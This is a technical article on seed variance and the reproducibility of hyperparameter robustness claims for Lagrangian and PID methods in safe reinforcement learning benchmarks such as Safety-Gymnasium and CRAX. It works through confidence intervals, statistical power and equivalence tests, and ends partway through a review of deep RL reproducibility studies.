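# Seed variance and the reproducibility of hyperparameter robustness claims in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

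## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a robustness claim says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unwanted events such as a robot driving into a hazard. The aim is to find a policy that achieves a high return while keeping the cost within a limit.

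Many algorithms for this purpose subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight during training. The speed of that adjustment is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher fixes before training starts. Papers that propose such an algorithm often also claim that it is robust, meaning that performance changes little over a stated range of hyperparameter values. This matters to users because each value they try requires another training run, which on a physical robot may mean more collisions. The claim is hard to check because training is random. The same code with the same settings can give different results with different random seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the initial network, the layout of the environment and the noise in the actions). With only a few runs per setting, chance can hide a real difference or produce an apparent one where none exists.

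### The constrained problem

The usual formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected cost over an episode. The problem is:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

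A policy that meets the condition is feasible. Both quantities are averages over episodes, so a feasible policy can still exceed d in individual episodes. For example, a robot with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half is feasible at d = 25. Textbook versions also discount rewards and costs that arrive later in an episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses plain sums instead, and benchmark results are mostly reported that way.

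Ray and colleagues object to running an ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty per unit of cost, because nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training.

### The multiplier and its update rules

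Lagrangian methods let the algorithm find the penalty. They fold the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the policy that makes it largest while the multiplier λ makes it smallest. The multiplier works as an exchange rate. At λ = 0.5, a change in behaviour that adds one unit of cost pays off only if it adds more than half a unit of return. For an infeasible policy the expression shrinks without end as λ grows, so no infeasible policy can be the solution. For a policy comfortably inside the limit the smallest value comes at λ = 0, and the penalty vanishes.

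In practice the algorithm alternates between the two. It improves the policy for a while at the current λ, measures the average episodic cost, and then moves λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. Methods of this family also go by the name primal-dual. When the policy step comes from PPO, a widely used algorithm that keeps each change of the policy small, the combination is PPO-Lagrangian.

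If λ = 0.50, η = 0.01, the cost limit is 25 and the measured cost is 40, the new multiplier is 0.50 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.65. With η = 0.1, it would be 2.00. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library (described below), states that the agent may end with a low reward if η or the starting value of λ is large, and may violate the constraint if these values are small. It calls these algorithms sensitive to hyperparameter selection and lists the need for different hyperparameters on different tasks as one of their problems.

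The gradient rule has another weakness, which comes from its memory. Suppose the cost now falls from 40 to 32 and then to 26. Each of these values is still above 25, so λ keeps rising, and it peaks just when the cost reaches the limit and the pressure ought to ease. The policy then overshoots into excessive caution, λ drains away slowly, the cost climbs again, and the cycle may repeat. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of an integral controller, a device that reacts only to the accumulated error. Control engineers ordinarily add two more terms, and the PID Lagrangian method does the same for the multiplier. After each measurement it computes

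- the violation Δ = cost − d,
- the accumulated violation I ← max(0, I + Δ),
- the rise in cost since the previous measurement, D = max(0, cost − previous cost),

and sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

When K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the gradient rule, with the integral gain K_I in place of η. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term because it removes violations that would otherwise persist at the end of training. The proportional gain K_P adds a penalty proportional to the current violation, which speeds up the response and lets the penalty ease as soon as the cost starts to fall. The derivative gain K_D raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even below the limit, and so acts before a violation occurs. Because D cannot be negative, the derivative term never impedes a fall in cost.

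The table shows both rules applied to the same three costs. The PID column uses K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02, K_D = 0.01, an initial accumulated violation of 50 and a previous cost of 30. These numbers are illustrative, and in real training the costs would respond to the multiplier.

| Measured cost | λ under the gradient rule | λ under the PID rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
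| 26 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The first PID entry is 0.01 × 65 + 0.02 × 15 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.05. The PID multiplier jumps immediately and is already falling while the gradient rule is still increasing λ.

The damping has some theoretical support. For a smooth problem with objective f and constraint g(x) = 0, the gradient updates in continuous time obey the equation of a forced oscillator, ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0, where α is the multiplier's learning rate and the matrix A, built from the second derivatives of f and g, supplies the friction. Stooke and colleagues show that a proportional term of strength β replaces A with A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can add friction but not reduce it. The argument assumes that g is measured exactly, and they leave the choice of gains to future work. In deep reinforcement learning the cost is a noisy estimate from a batch of episodes,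 so they smooth the proportional and derivative inputs. The controller also has more settings than the rule it replaces, and the claim that it is less sensitive to them is an experimental one that does not follow from the formula alone.

One source of sensitivity is the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues consider two tasks that are identical except that one multiplies every reward by ρ. The best policy is the same in both, but the multiplier λ that produces it is ρ times as large in the scaled task, so the starting value of λ and all three gains must also be multiplied by ρ for training to proceed the same way. Making the rewards ten times as large without changing the gains has the same effect on the controller as dividing its gains by ten. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues scale the cost part of each policy update by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost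 gradient's length, so that a given λ has roughly the same effect on either task.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, released in November 2019, has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot can face a Goal task (reach a series of places), a Button task (press the right buttons) or a Push task (move a box to a target). Each task has two levels of hazard density, which makes 18 constrained environments, and every episode begins with a new random layout. The cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 for any other step. The suite leaves the cost limit to the user. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used a limit of d = 25 with episodes of 1,000 steps, which permits one unsafe step in forty on average. Later work has largely kept this limit.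 They trained each algorithm with three seeds and hand-tuned the hyperparameters for each class of algorithm. They warned readers not to take the results as the best each class could do.

Safety Gym depended on software that was no longer supported after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added a racing car and a four-legged ant as robots, more navigation tasks, and a set of velocity tasks in which a simulated walker, hopper or similar body earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. They also included a library of algorithms, SafePO, and the cost limit was again 25. Ji and colleagues saw little difference in reward between algorithms on velocity tasks, but pronounced oscillations on navigation tasks, which have random layouts. This difference matters for any study of seeds. They also changed the physical parameters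 of Point and Car to make the robots less shaky, so tasks with the same name differ slightly between the two suites.

OmniSafe, by an overlapping team at Peking University, contains algorithms for such environments, not the environments themselves. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *OmniSafe*, which lists six on-policy primal-dual algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and a PPO version of the PID method. Researchers often run Safety-Gymnasium tasks with OmniSafe's implementations and default settings, so those defaults are part of the evidence.

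The newest of these benchmarks, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), moves the simulation onto graphics processors. It has eight families of tasks at three levels of difficulty, with results reported over ten seeds, again with a limit of 25. Some tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium but have denser hazards, and Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on these are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers.

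### What "robust" can mean

The result of a run, one training of one agent from scratch, is a pair of numbers that depends on at least five things:

(return, cost) = F(algorithm, configuration, task, seed, codebase).

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and the cost limit counts here as part of the task. Return and cost need to be considered together because, under the rules that Ray and colleagues propose, any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that keeps it, regardless of return. Between two feasible agents, one dominates if it is better on return or on average cost over the whole of training, and no worse on the other. If the limit is 25, a rise in average cost from 24 to 26 can therefore undo a lead in return. A sweep (a set of runs over chosen hyperparameter values) can also show little variation in one measure and a lot in the other.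 Tomilin and colleagues report robust safety but not robust performance for three constrained methods, since cost stayed close to the limit across most configurations while reward depended strongly on settings that the methods share with ordinary reinforcement learning.

To be testable, a robustness claim must specify a range of configurations, a set of tasks, a codebase and a tolerance. The claim is then that, across those configurations, the mean return over seeds varies by no more than the tolerance and the mean cost stays at or below the limit. Few papers include all of these details, and "robust to hyperparameters" on its own can mean at least three different things.

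- One setting works on many tasks. Someone who faces a new task can take the published values and expect a sensible result.
- Many settings work on one task. The user still has to find the right region for each task, but the region is wide and hard to miss.
- The ranking of methods does not depend on the setting. Method A beats method B at every value in the range, even if both get worse towards its ends.

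None of these implies the others. Suppose K_I works from 0.0001 to 0.01 on some task. By the scaling argument, a twin task with rewards ten times as large has a good range from 0.001 to 0.1, provided the other gains and the starting multiplier scale along with K_I, so values between 0.001 and 0.01 work on both tasks. If the rewards are a thousand times as large, the good range runs from 0.1 to 10 and the two ranges no longer overlap. Each task still tolerates a hundredfold range of K_I, but no single value works on both. Conversely, a method may need a very precise value that happens to be the same on every task. Rankings are a separate matter. As a shared setting moves away from its best value, two methods can both get worse and keep their order, or one can overtake the other while both remain feasible.

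Stooke and colleagues make two of these claims and keep them fairly distinct. Their claim that PID control "improves hyperparameter robustness in every constrained RL environment we tested" rests mainly on varying K_I within each environment, so it is about how wide the good region is on each task. It establishes only that the region is wider than under the plain Lagrangian rule, not how wide it is. The gradient rescaling is their attempt to make one setting work for several tasks. The complaint on the OmniSafe page that different tasks need different hyperparameters is about transfer across tasks. It is aimed at Lagrangian methods in general, so it does not contradict a finding of wide regions under PID control.

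### Rerunning and testing afresh

A claim of this kind can fail to reproduce when any of the arguments of F changes. New seeds may give different averages and show that a flat sweep was luck. New tasks or a new limit may shift the good region, because the multiplier that balances return against cost depends on both. Another codebase may differ in details such as how it scales rewards or smooths cost estimates, so that the same nominal η has a different effect. A different tuning effort may also change the comparison. If researchers spent much longer tuning their own method than its rival, the method's advantage may shrink once somebody tunes both with equal care.

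Rerunning an experiment means executing the original code with the original configuration, tasks and seeds. Agreement shows that the published numbers come from the published code, which is useful to know, but it cannot show whether the result was due to luck, because the seeds are the same. A fresh test changes at least one argument of F and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The mildest version keeps the code and draws new seeds. More demanding versions reimplement the algorithm, use other tasks or limits, or repeat the tuning from the beginning.

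If a rerun fails, something in the published record is wrong or missing. If a test on a new task fails, the original result may still be correct for the original tasks, but the wider claim that readers took from it has failed. When the algorithm is the same but the implementation is new, the cause of a failure can be hard to identify, because one version may have a bug or the original success may have depended on a detail missing from the paper.

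A reimplementation can match published scores without testing a robustness claim. Ji and colleagues report in the OmniSafe paper that they tested their implementations on Safety Gym and velocity tasks to confirm consistency with the original papers' results. This is a stronger test than rerunning the original code, because the implementations are new. But one good configuration is enough to match a score, and a robustness claim is about the configurations around it. Testing that claim requires repeating the hyperparameter sweep with enough seeds at each point to tell a flat curve from a noisy one.

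## How much results vary between seeds, and what a few seeds can show

The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs of one configuration and on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect or rule out. Standard statistical methods relate these quantities, but the variation has to be measured in experiments. The largest such experiment on a safe reinforcement learning benchmark so far used twenty seeds.

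### The interval around a mean

Suppose a researcher trains one configuration on one task with n seeds and records a score for each run, such as the average return near the end of training. The scores x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from the distribution of scores this configuration could produce, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Across repeated experiments, the sample mean x̄ has standard deviation σ/√n. If the scores were normally distributed and σ were known, x̄ would lie within 1.96σ/√n of μ in 95% of experiments.

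In practice the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, by s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)). The ratio

T = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

then follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution, because s sometimes comes out far too small and inflates T. Let t* be the value that |T| stays below 95% of the time. Rearranging |T| ≤ t* gives the 95% confidence interval for the mean, x̄ ± t*·s/√n. The third column of the table gives its half-width in units of s. The last column concerns comparisons between two methods, which come next.

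| Seeds n | t* | Half-width of the 95% interval, in s | Difference detectable with 80% power, n seeds per method, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.9 |

With a mean return of 40 and a sample standard deviation s of 10, three seeds give a 95% interval from 15 to 65, and ten seeds give one from 33 to 47. Much of the narrowing from the first few added seeds comes from a more precise estimate of the true standard deviation σ. With three seeds, the 95% interval for σ runs from about half of s to more than six times s, so three runs that agree closely are poor evidence that a fourth will agree with them.

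Training more seeds usually makes the overall mean much more precise than testing each trained policy on more episodes. If n is the number of separate training runs, m the number of test episodes per run, σ the standard deviation between runs, and τ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, the variance of the overall mean is σ²/n + τ²/(nm). For σ = 10, τ = 30, n = 3 and m = 100, the variance is 33.3 + 3.0 = 36.3. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it by only 2.7, while three more seeds would halve it.

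### How large a difference a few seeds can detect

Now take two methods, or two configurations of one method, with n seeds each and the same σ. The difference between their means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a researcher declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing the true gap as δσ and solving δ = 2.80√(2/n) for n gives

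n ≈ 16/δ² seeds per method.

A gap of one standard deviation needs 16 seeds per method, half a standard deviation needs 64, and a quarter needs 256.

By this rule, four seeds per method can reliably detect a gap of two standard deviations, but the rule treats σ as known. With the t distribution, the detectable gap rises to 2.4 standard deviations. In the example with σ = 10 and a return of 40, that is 24 points, more than half the return. If the true gap is one standard deviation, the chance of a significant result is only about 22%. When a result is significant, the observed gap will tend to be larger than the true gap, because it has to exceed 1.73 s to reach significance.

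Using three seeds per method also limits how small a p-value can be. An exact permutation test considers all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three and finds the share with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20 = 0.05, and the smallest two-sided one is 0.10. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) faced this limit in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, where they added scores from a frozen image-and-text model to PPO-Lagrangian in simulated driving. On a racing task, the mean training cost was 30.5 with one component of their method and 40.2 without it, with three seeds on each side. The reduction looks useful given the cost limit of 25, but the one-sided test gave p = 0.30, and for one of the three seeds the cost was higher with the component. They concluded that the comparison could not establish an effect.

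### Flat sweeps and equivalence

The same arithmetic applies to robustness claims. A researcher who runs four seeds at each of five settings and finds no significant difference has mainly learned that the settings do not differ by two or three standard deviations. Four seeds per setting would usually be too few to detect a drop of one standard deviation. If "no significant effect" counts as evidence of robustness, running fewer seeds makes robustness easier to claim, because real differences are more likely to be missed.

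An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two settings perform about the same. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would still count as small. Afterwards, they compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the settings and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss larger than Δ and one against a gain larger than Δ. Noise widens the interval, which makes equivalence harder to claim.

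The half-width of this interval, in units of s, is about 1.74 with three seeds per setting, 1.37 with four, 0.78 with ten and 0.53 with twenty. With a return of 40 and s = 10, as before, two settings with four seeds each could have the same observed mean while their true means differ by as much as 14 points, about a third of the return. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two identical settings are equivalent, a researcher needs roughly 17(σ/Δ)² seeds for each. If σ is 25% of the mean and the margin Δ is 10%, that is about 107 seeds per setting.

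In a sweep, every setting has to pass the test against the reference setting. This requirement does not raise the risk of a false claim, but it lowers the chance that a truly flat sweep succeeds. Cost needs a one-sided test, in which the upper confidence bound on the mean cost must stay below the limit. Lagrangian methods have difficulty passing this test because they steer the average cost towards the limit. If the true mean is exactly at a limit of 25, the one-sided 95% bound will lie above 25 in 95% of experiments, however many seeds there are. A workable claim therefore also needs a tolerance on cost, such as requiring the mean to stay below 26.

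### Why the best of several configurations looks too good

Noise can also make a flat sweep look uneven. Suppose k configurations all have the same true mean μ, and the researcher runs n seeds of each. The k sample means scatter around μ with standard error σ/√n, and the highest exceeds μ by more, on average, as k grows. For normal noise, the average excess is 1.16 standard errors at k = 5 and 1.97 at k = 25.

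With μ = 40, σ = 10 and three seeds, the standard error is 5.8. The best of five identical configurations will show an average return of about 46.7, and the best of 25 about 51.3. With ten seeds, these figures fall to 43.7 and 46.2. The worst configuration falls below 40 by the same amount, so five identical configurations with three seeds each will show a gap of about 13 points between best and worst, which someone could easily mistake for sensitivity to hyperparameters.

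The bias matters most when two methods receive different amounts of tuning. If a researcher tries 25 configurations of a new method but only one of its rival, and reports the original runs of the best configuration, the new method leads by 11 points on average even if the two are equally good. Rerunning the chosen configuration with fresh seeds and reporting only those runs removes the bias. The bias is smaller if some configurations really are much better than others, because the choice then depends less on luck.

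In constrained problems, researchers also select configurations on cost. Suppose five configurations each have a true mean cost of 26, just over the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. With three seeds, each configuration has a 19% chance of an observed mean at or below 25, and there is a 66% chance that at least one of the five appears feasible. If the researcher then picks the configuration with the highest return among those that appear feasible, the reported return is likely to be too high and the reported cost too low.

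### A ten-seed comparison of two multiplier updates

Ten seeds are more than most comparisons of Lagrangian methods use, but they can still be too few to rank the methods. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of updating the Lagrange multiplier on SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task that rewards the Point robot for circling. At a cost limit of 25, the return was 41.80 ± 10.25 with the gradient update and 46.10 ± 0.96 with the PID update, where ± gives the standard deviation over ten seeds.

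The difference is 4.30 and its standard error is √(10.25²/10 + 0.96²/10) = 3.26, so t = 1.32. Because the two spreads are so unequal, the appropriate t-test is Welch's, with about nine degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.26. The p-value is about 0.22, and the 95% interval for the advantage of PID runs from −3.0 to 11.6. The data are compatible with both no difference in mean return and a gain of a quarter.

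The spreads differ by a factor of more than ten, and one or two failed runs would be enough to explain the difference. If nine gradient runs had reached 45.0 and the tenth had stopped at 12.6, the mean would be 41.8 and the standard deviation 10.2. Eight runs at 46.7 and two at 22.4 would give nearly the same figures. In both cases, the successful runs are about as good as the PID runs. The means and standard deviations cannot confirm that any runs failed, because many other sets of ten scores would fit them equally well.

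A t-test is poorly suited to detecting failures of this kind. Suppose every run of both methods scores the same, except for one run of the first method that scores g lower. With n seeds per method, the difference in means and its standard error are both g/n, so t equals 1 however large g is. With ten seeds per method, two equal failures give t = 1.5, three give 1.96, and it takes four to exceed the significance threshold. A summary such as the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs, would be unaffected by one or two failures.

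One or two failures are also weak evidence that PID control makes training more reliable, even if it doesn't improve the successful runs. If two of twenty runs fail purely at random, both belong to the same method 47% of the time.

Mean costs were 19.94 ± 7.73 under the gradient update and 23.37 ± 6.63 under PID, so both methods were feasible on average. The one-sided 95% upper bounds are 24.4 and 27.2, respectively. These numbers support feasibility more strongly for the gradient update, which further complicates the ranking.

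### CRAX's twenty-seed experiment

Tomilin and colleagues directly measured the effect of adding seeds. They trained eight algorithms (plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account) on the easiest level of all eight CRAX task families, with 20 seeds for each combination of algorithm and task, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. Their simulator is fast enough to make this many runs practical. They estimate that the full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

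For each number of seeds, they divided the half-width of the 95% confidence interval on the final score by the mean, then averaged this percentage over the eight algorithms and over return and cost. Across tasks, the result was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In their training curves with three seeds, the intervals overlap for most of training, so the ranking of the methods remains unclear.

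The tasks differ widely around this average. At two seeds, Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, reached 382%. If the 90% is a plain average over the eight tasks, Spider Lift alone contributes more than half of it, and the other seven average about 48%. Spider Lift's figure is so high partly because the scatter is divided by the mean return. One algorithm, FOCOPS, earned a return of only 0.4 on this task in the main ten-seed results, and even modest scatter is a large percentage of such a small number.

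Tomilin and colleagues do not state how they computed the intervals. If they used the t-distribution, dividing the half-widths by 8.98, 2.48 and 1.24, the multipliers for two, three and five seeds, gives standard deviations of 10%, 16% and 18% of the mean. Some rise is expected because the sample standard deviation underestimates the true value σ on average in small samples, by 20% with two runs and 6% with five. After correction, the values at three and five seeds agree at 18% to 19%. If the intervals had used the normal factor 1.96 instead, the implied standard deviation would fall from 65% to 25% as seeds were added, which makes little sense for a fixed population of runs. They were therefore probably t-intervals, in which case much of the steep early drop in their width comes from the t correction for an unknown σ.

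From these figures Tomilin and colleagues conclude that adding seeds beyond five helps little on most tasks. They are right about the gain from each extra seed, measured in percentage points. The third seed removes 50 points, the fourth and fifth remove 9 each, and by the t-table the next five would remove about 2 each. But these gains add up, and ten seeds give an interval 42% narrower than five, while twenty give one 62% narrower. At a spread of 18%, the smallest gap between two methods that a researcher can reliably detect falls from 36% of the mean at five seeds to 24% at ten and 16% at twenty. Many published gaps are smaller than that. On Reacher Reach, for example, PPO-Lagrangian scores 100.2 in the main results and its PID version scores 89.4, a gap of 11%. If runs on that task have a spread of 18%, confirming such a gap would take about 40 seeds per method.

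The case for more seeds is stronger on hard tasks. With ten seeds, the appendix gives a confidence interval half-width of around 30% of the mean for Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, against about 5% for Point Goal and Point Circle. A half-width of 30% at ten seeds implies a standard deviation of 42% of the mean, and reducing it to 10% would take about 70 seeds. The main text gives the same 30% for the hardest tasks at 20 seeds, but with that standard deviation the half-width should be 20%. Either one of the statements is imprecise or the later seeds included new failures that kept the interval wide. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the remaining width to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

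Rare failures would also explain the oddest result. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at twenty because the first three runs happened to agree and the next seventeen did not. If scores were normally distributed, this would happen about 3% or 4% of the time for a single algorithm and measure. Here it happened to an average over eight algorithms and two measures, on two of the eight tasks, which normal noise is very unlikely to produce. If one run in ten fails, three seeds will show no failures 73% of the time, five seeds 59%, ten seeds 35% and twenty seeds 12%. The seeds beyond the fifth are therefore among the most useful for finding out whether a safety method sometimes breaks down.

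These noise levels help in interpreting the hyperparameter sweeps in the same paper, which use three seeds per setting. When Tomilin and colleagues set the integral gain K_I of the PID method to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the returns on Point Goal were 34.3, 34.6 and 34.2. If this method's scatter on that task is as low as the average algorithm's (about 7%), three seeds can rule out changes larger than about 13%, and the similar returns are good evidence that K_I has little effect over this range. On Point Push the returns were 38.2, 20.8 and 36.3. With a scatter of 42%, the equivalence interval for two settings extends about 73% of the mean on either side of the observed difference, so the dip in the middle may be noise, or K_I may matter a great deal. The ten-seed result for the middle setting, 17.2, makes its low score more credible, but the other two settings still have only three runs each.

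Scores in the three-seed sweep also differ from the ten-seed main results by more than seeds can probably explain. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian with its base settings earned 56.8 in the sweep and 100.2 in the main results, after the same number of training steps. The other four methods in the sweep also scored lower than in the main results, and chance would rarely shift all five in the same direction by so much. Tomilin and colleagues describe their scores in one place as averages over 128 test episodes of the final policy and in another as sums from training episodes, so the two sets of results may measure slightly different things.

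### When the same seed gives a different run

With suitable software, repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a reinforcement learning interface for the robot simulator Gazebo and used PPO to train a drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. Each run lasted 500,000 steps in its own process, and they tested every saved policy on the same 20 episodes. The five same-seed runs produced identical network weights at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. The runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean.

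In the usual set-up, the agent and the simulator are separate programs that exchange messages through middleware, and the simulator keeps running while a message is in transit. An action may therefore take effect a few physics steps late, and the delay depends on how busy the computer is. Haridevan and colleagues built a version that runs the agent and the simulator in a single process. When they repeated identical actions from identical starting states 100 times, the trajectories drifted apart under the middleware but coincided in the single-process version. They held the hardware fixed and switched off random variation of the robot model. They guarantee repeatability only for numerical state observations, not for rendered images.

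Results from constrained experiments have been less consistent. Tetteh and Fleming reran five configurations on a FormulaOne racing task from Safety-Gymnasium. Returns differed by as much as 47% between two runs of the same configuration, and in four of the five pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other in at least one epoch. On a harder version of the track, they trained their method twice with the same five seeds and the same settings. The table gives the training cost averaged over the last ten epochs; the cost limit was 25.

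| Seed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Mean | 22.5 | 17.9 |

Seed 456 moved from well above the limit to less than half of it. Across the five seeds, the correlation between the two sets is −0.38 in these figures and 0.74 using the final epoch alone. Five points are too few to conclude from either value that the seed number predicts anything about the outcome.

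A second replication was accidental. Tetteh and Fleming meant to test a new calibration in the driving simulator MetaDrive, but found that the code had not applied it, which left them with a second batch of runs in the original configuration. They compared the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit. On the hardest setting, this share differed by 11.5 percentage points between the two batches over the four seeds they had in common, a difference nearly as large as the 12.2-point benefit they report for their method on that setting. Their interval for the benefit, based on ten seeds per method, excludes zero, but they treat the size of the effect as imprecise.

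Two runs with the same seed can still produce different results. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, often in an order that varies between runs, and the order may also differ between processor models. Reinforcement learning then magnifies these small differences. A change in the last digit of a weight can slightly alter an action, so that the robot touches an obstacle it would otherwise have missed, and from then on the agent trains on different data.

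Simulators may also draw random numbers that the seed does not control. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive generates new random traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario number, and that a simulator reused across episodes carries over some of its state. In Bullet Safety-Gym, another benchmark they used, the same seed did not reproduce the same starting position. For their MetaDrive tests, they fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for each episode, after which five repeated episodes matched exactly. They left the traffic random during training. They do not identify the cause of the FormulaOne divergence, but one possibility is that their runs shared a cluster containing several models of graphics processor.

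Exact reproducibility makes it much easier to find bugs, but it doesn't reduce the spread between seeds. Many researchers compare two methods seed by seed so that they need fewer runs, hoping that a shared seed makes both runs lucky or unlucky together and that taking the difference cancels some of the noise. That works only if the seed has a lasting influence on the result. If two runs of the same method with the same seed are barely related, runs of two different methods are unlikely to be related either, and researchers need the full seed counts in the table above.

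## What reproducibility studies of deep reinforcement learning found

Safe reinforcement learning took its policy updates, simulated robots and much of its experimental routine from ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises return and there is no cost signal. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups examined how reliable that field's results were. Most used tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a jointed body earns reward for moving forward. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper has one leg, and Walker2d and Humanoid are harder to balance. The velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium use similar bodies.

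### One configuration, two results

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, with five runs per setting. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, while DDPG reuses old experience to estimate the value of each action. After tuning, TRPO averaged a return of 3,995 on HalfCheetah over about 25,000 episodes, whereas the paper that introduced the code had reported 1,914. A new method that beat the lower figure may therefore have beaten only a badly tuned baseline.

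They then trained the best configuration ten times, changing only the seed, and randomly divided the runs into two groups of five. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18.

The HalfCheetah p-value needs some care because Islam and colleagues averaged their test over the whole of training. The reported t and p values do not fit a single test on ten scores, where t = 9.09 would give p of about 0.00002. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so an exact permutation test on one score per run could not give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The experiment shows that two sets of five seeds can appear to differ when only the seeds have changed, but a single split cannot show how often this happens.

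*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the same split with the same figures, so the two papers contain only one such result between them. Its other experiments add PPO and ACKTR, again with five seeds per setting, and show some effects far too large for seeds to explain. On Hopper, PPO's mean return was 2,790 (standard error 62) when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and 61 (standard error 33) when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Yet Islam and colleagues had found the larger network best for both TRPO and DDPG. Henderson and colleagues report that updates with the large network moved the policy about 34 times as far as updates with the small one, so a researcher who enlarges the network may also have to change the settings that limit the size of each update. A sweep that varies one hyperparameter at a time misses such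 interactions.

Other differences in their tables are less certain. Changing the activation function of PPO's policy network from tanh to ReLU raised the HalfCheetah return by 35%, from 2,201 ± 323 to 2,971 ± 364 (± standard error). With five runs per setting, however, the t statistic is 1.58, below the 5% significance threshold of 2.31. On Walker2d, ACKTR beat DDPG by 44%, but the 95% interval runs from −81% to +112%.

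Results also depended on the task and the code. DDPG had the highest return of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper. Three implementations of TRPO, run on HalfCheetah with the same network and nominal hyperparameters, had returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

### How often identical algorithms seem to differ

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) first runs the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah with two sets of five seeds and compares the results as if they came from different algorithms. Welch's t-test gives p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference (computed by resampling the observed runs many times) extends from 259 to 1,564. Both tests wrongly indicate that one algorithm is better.

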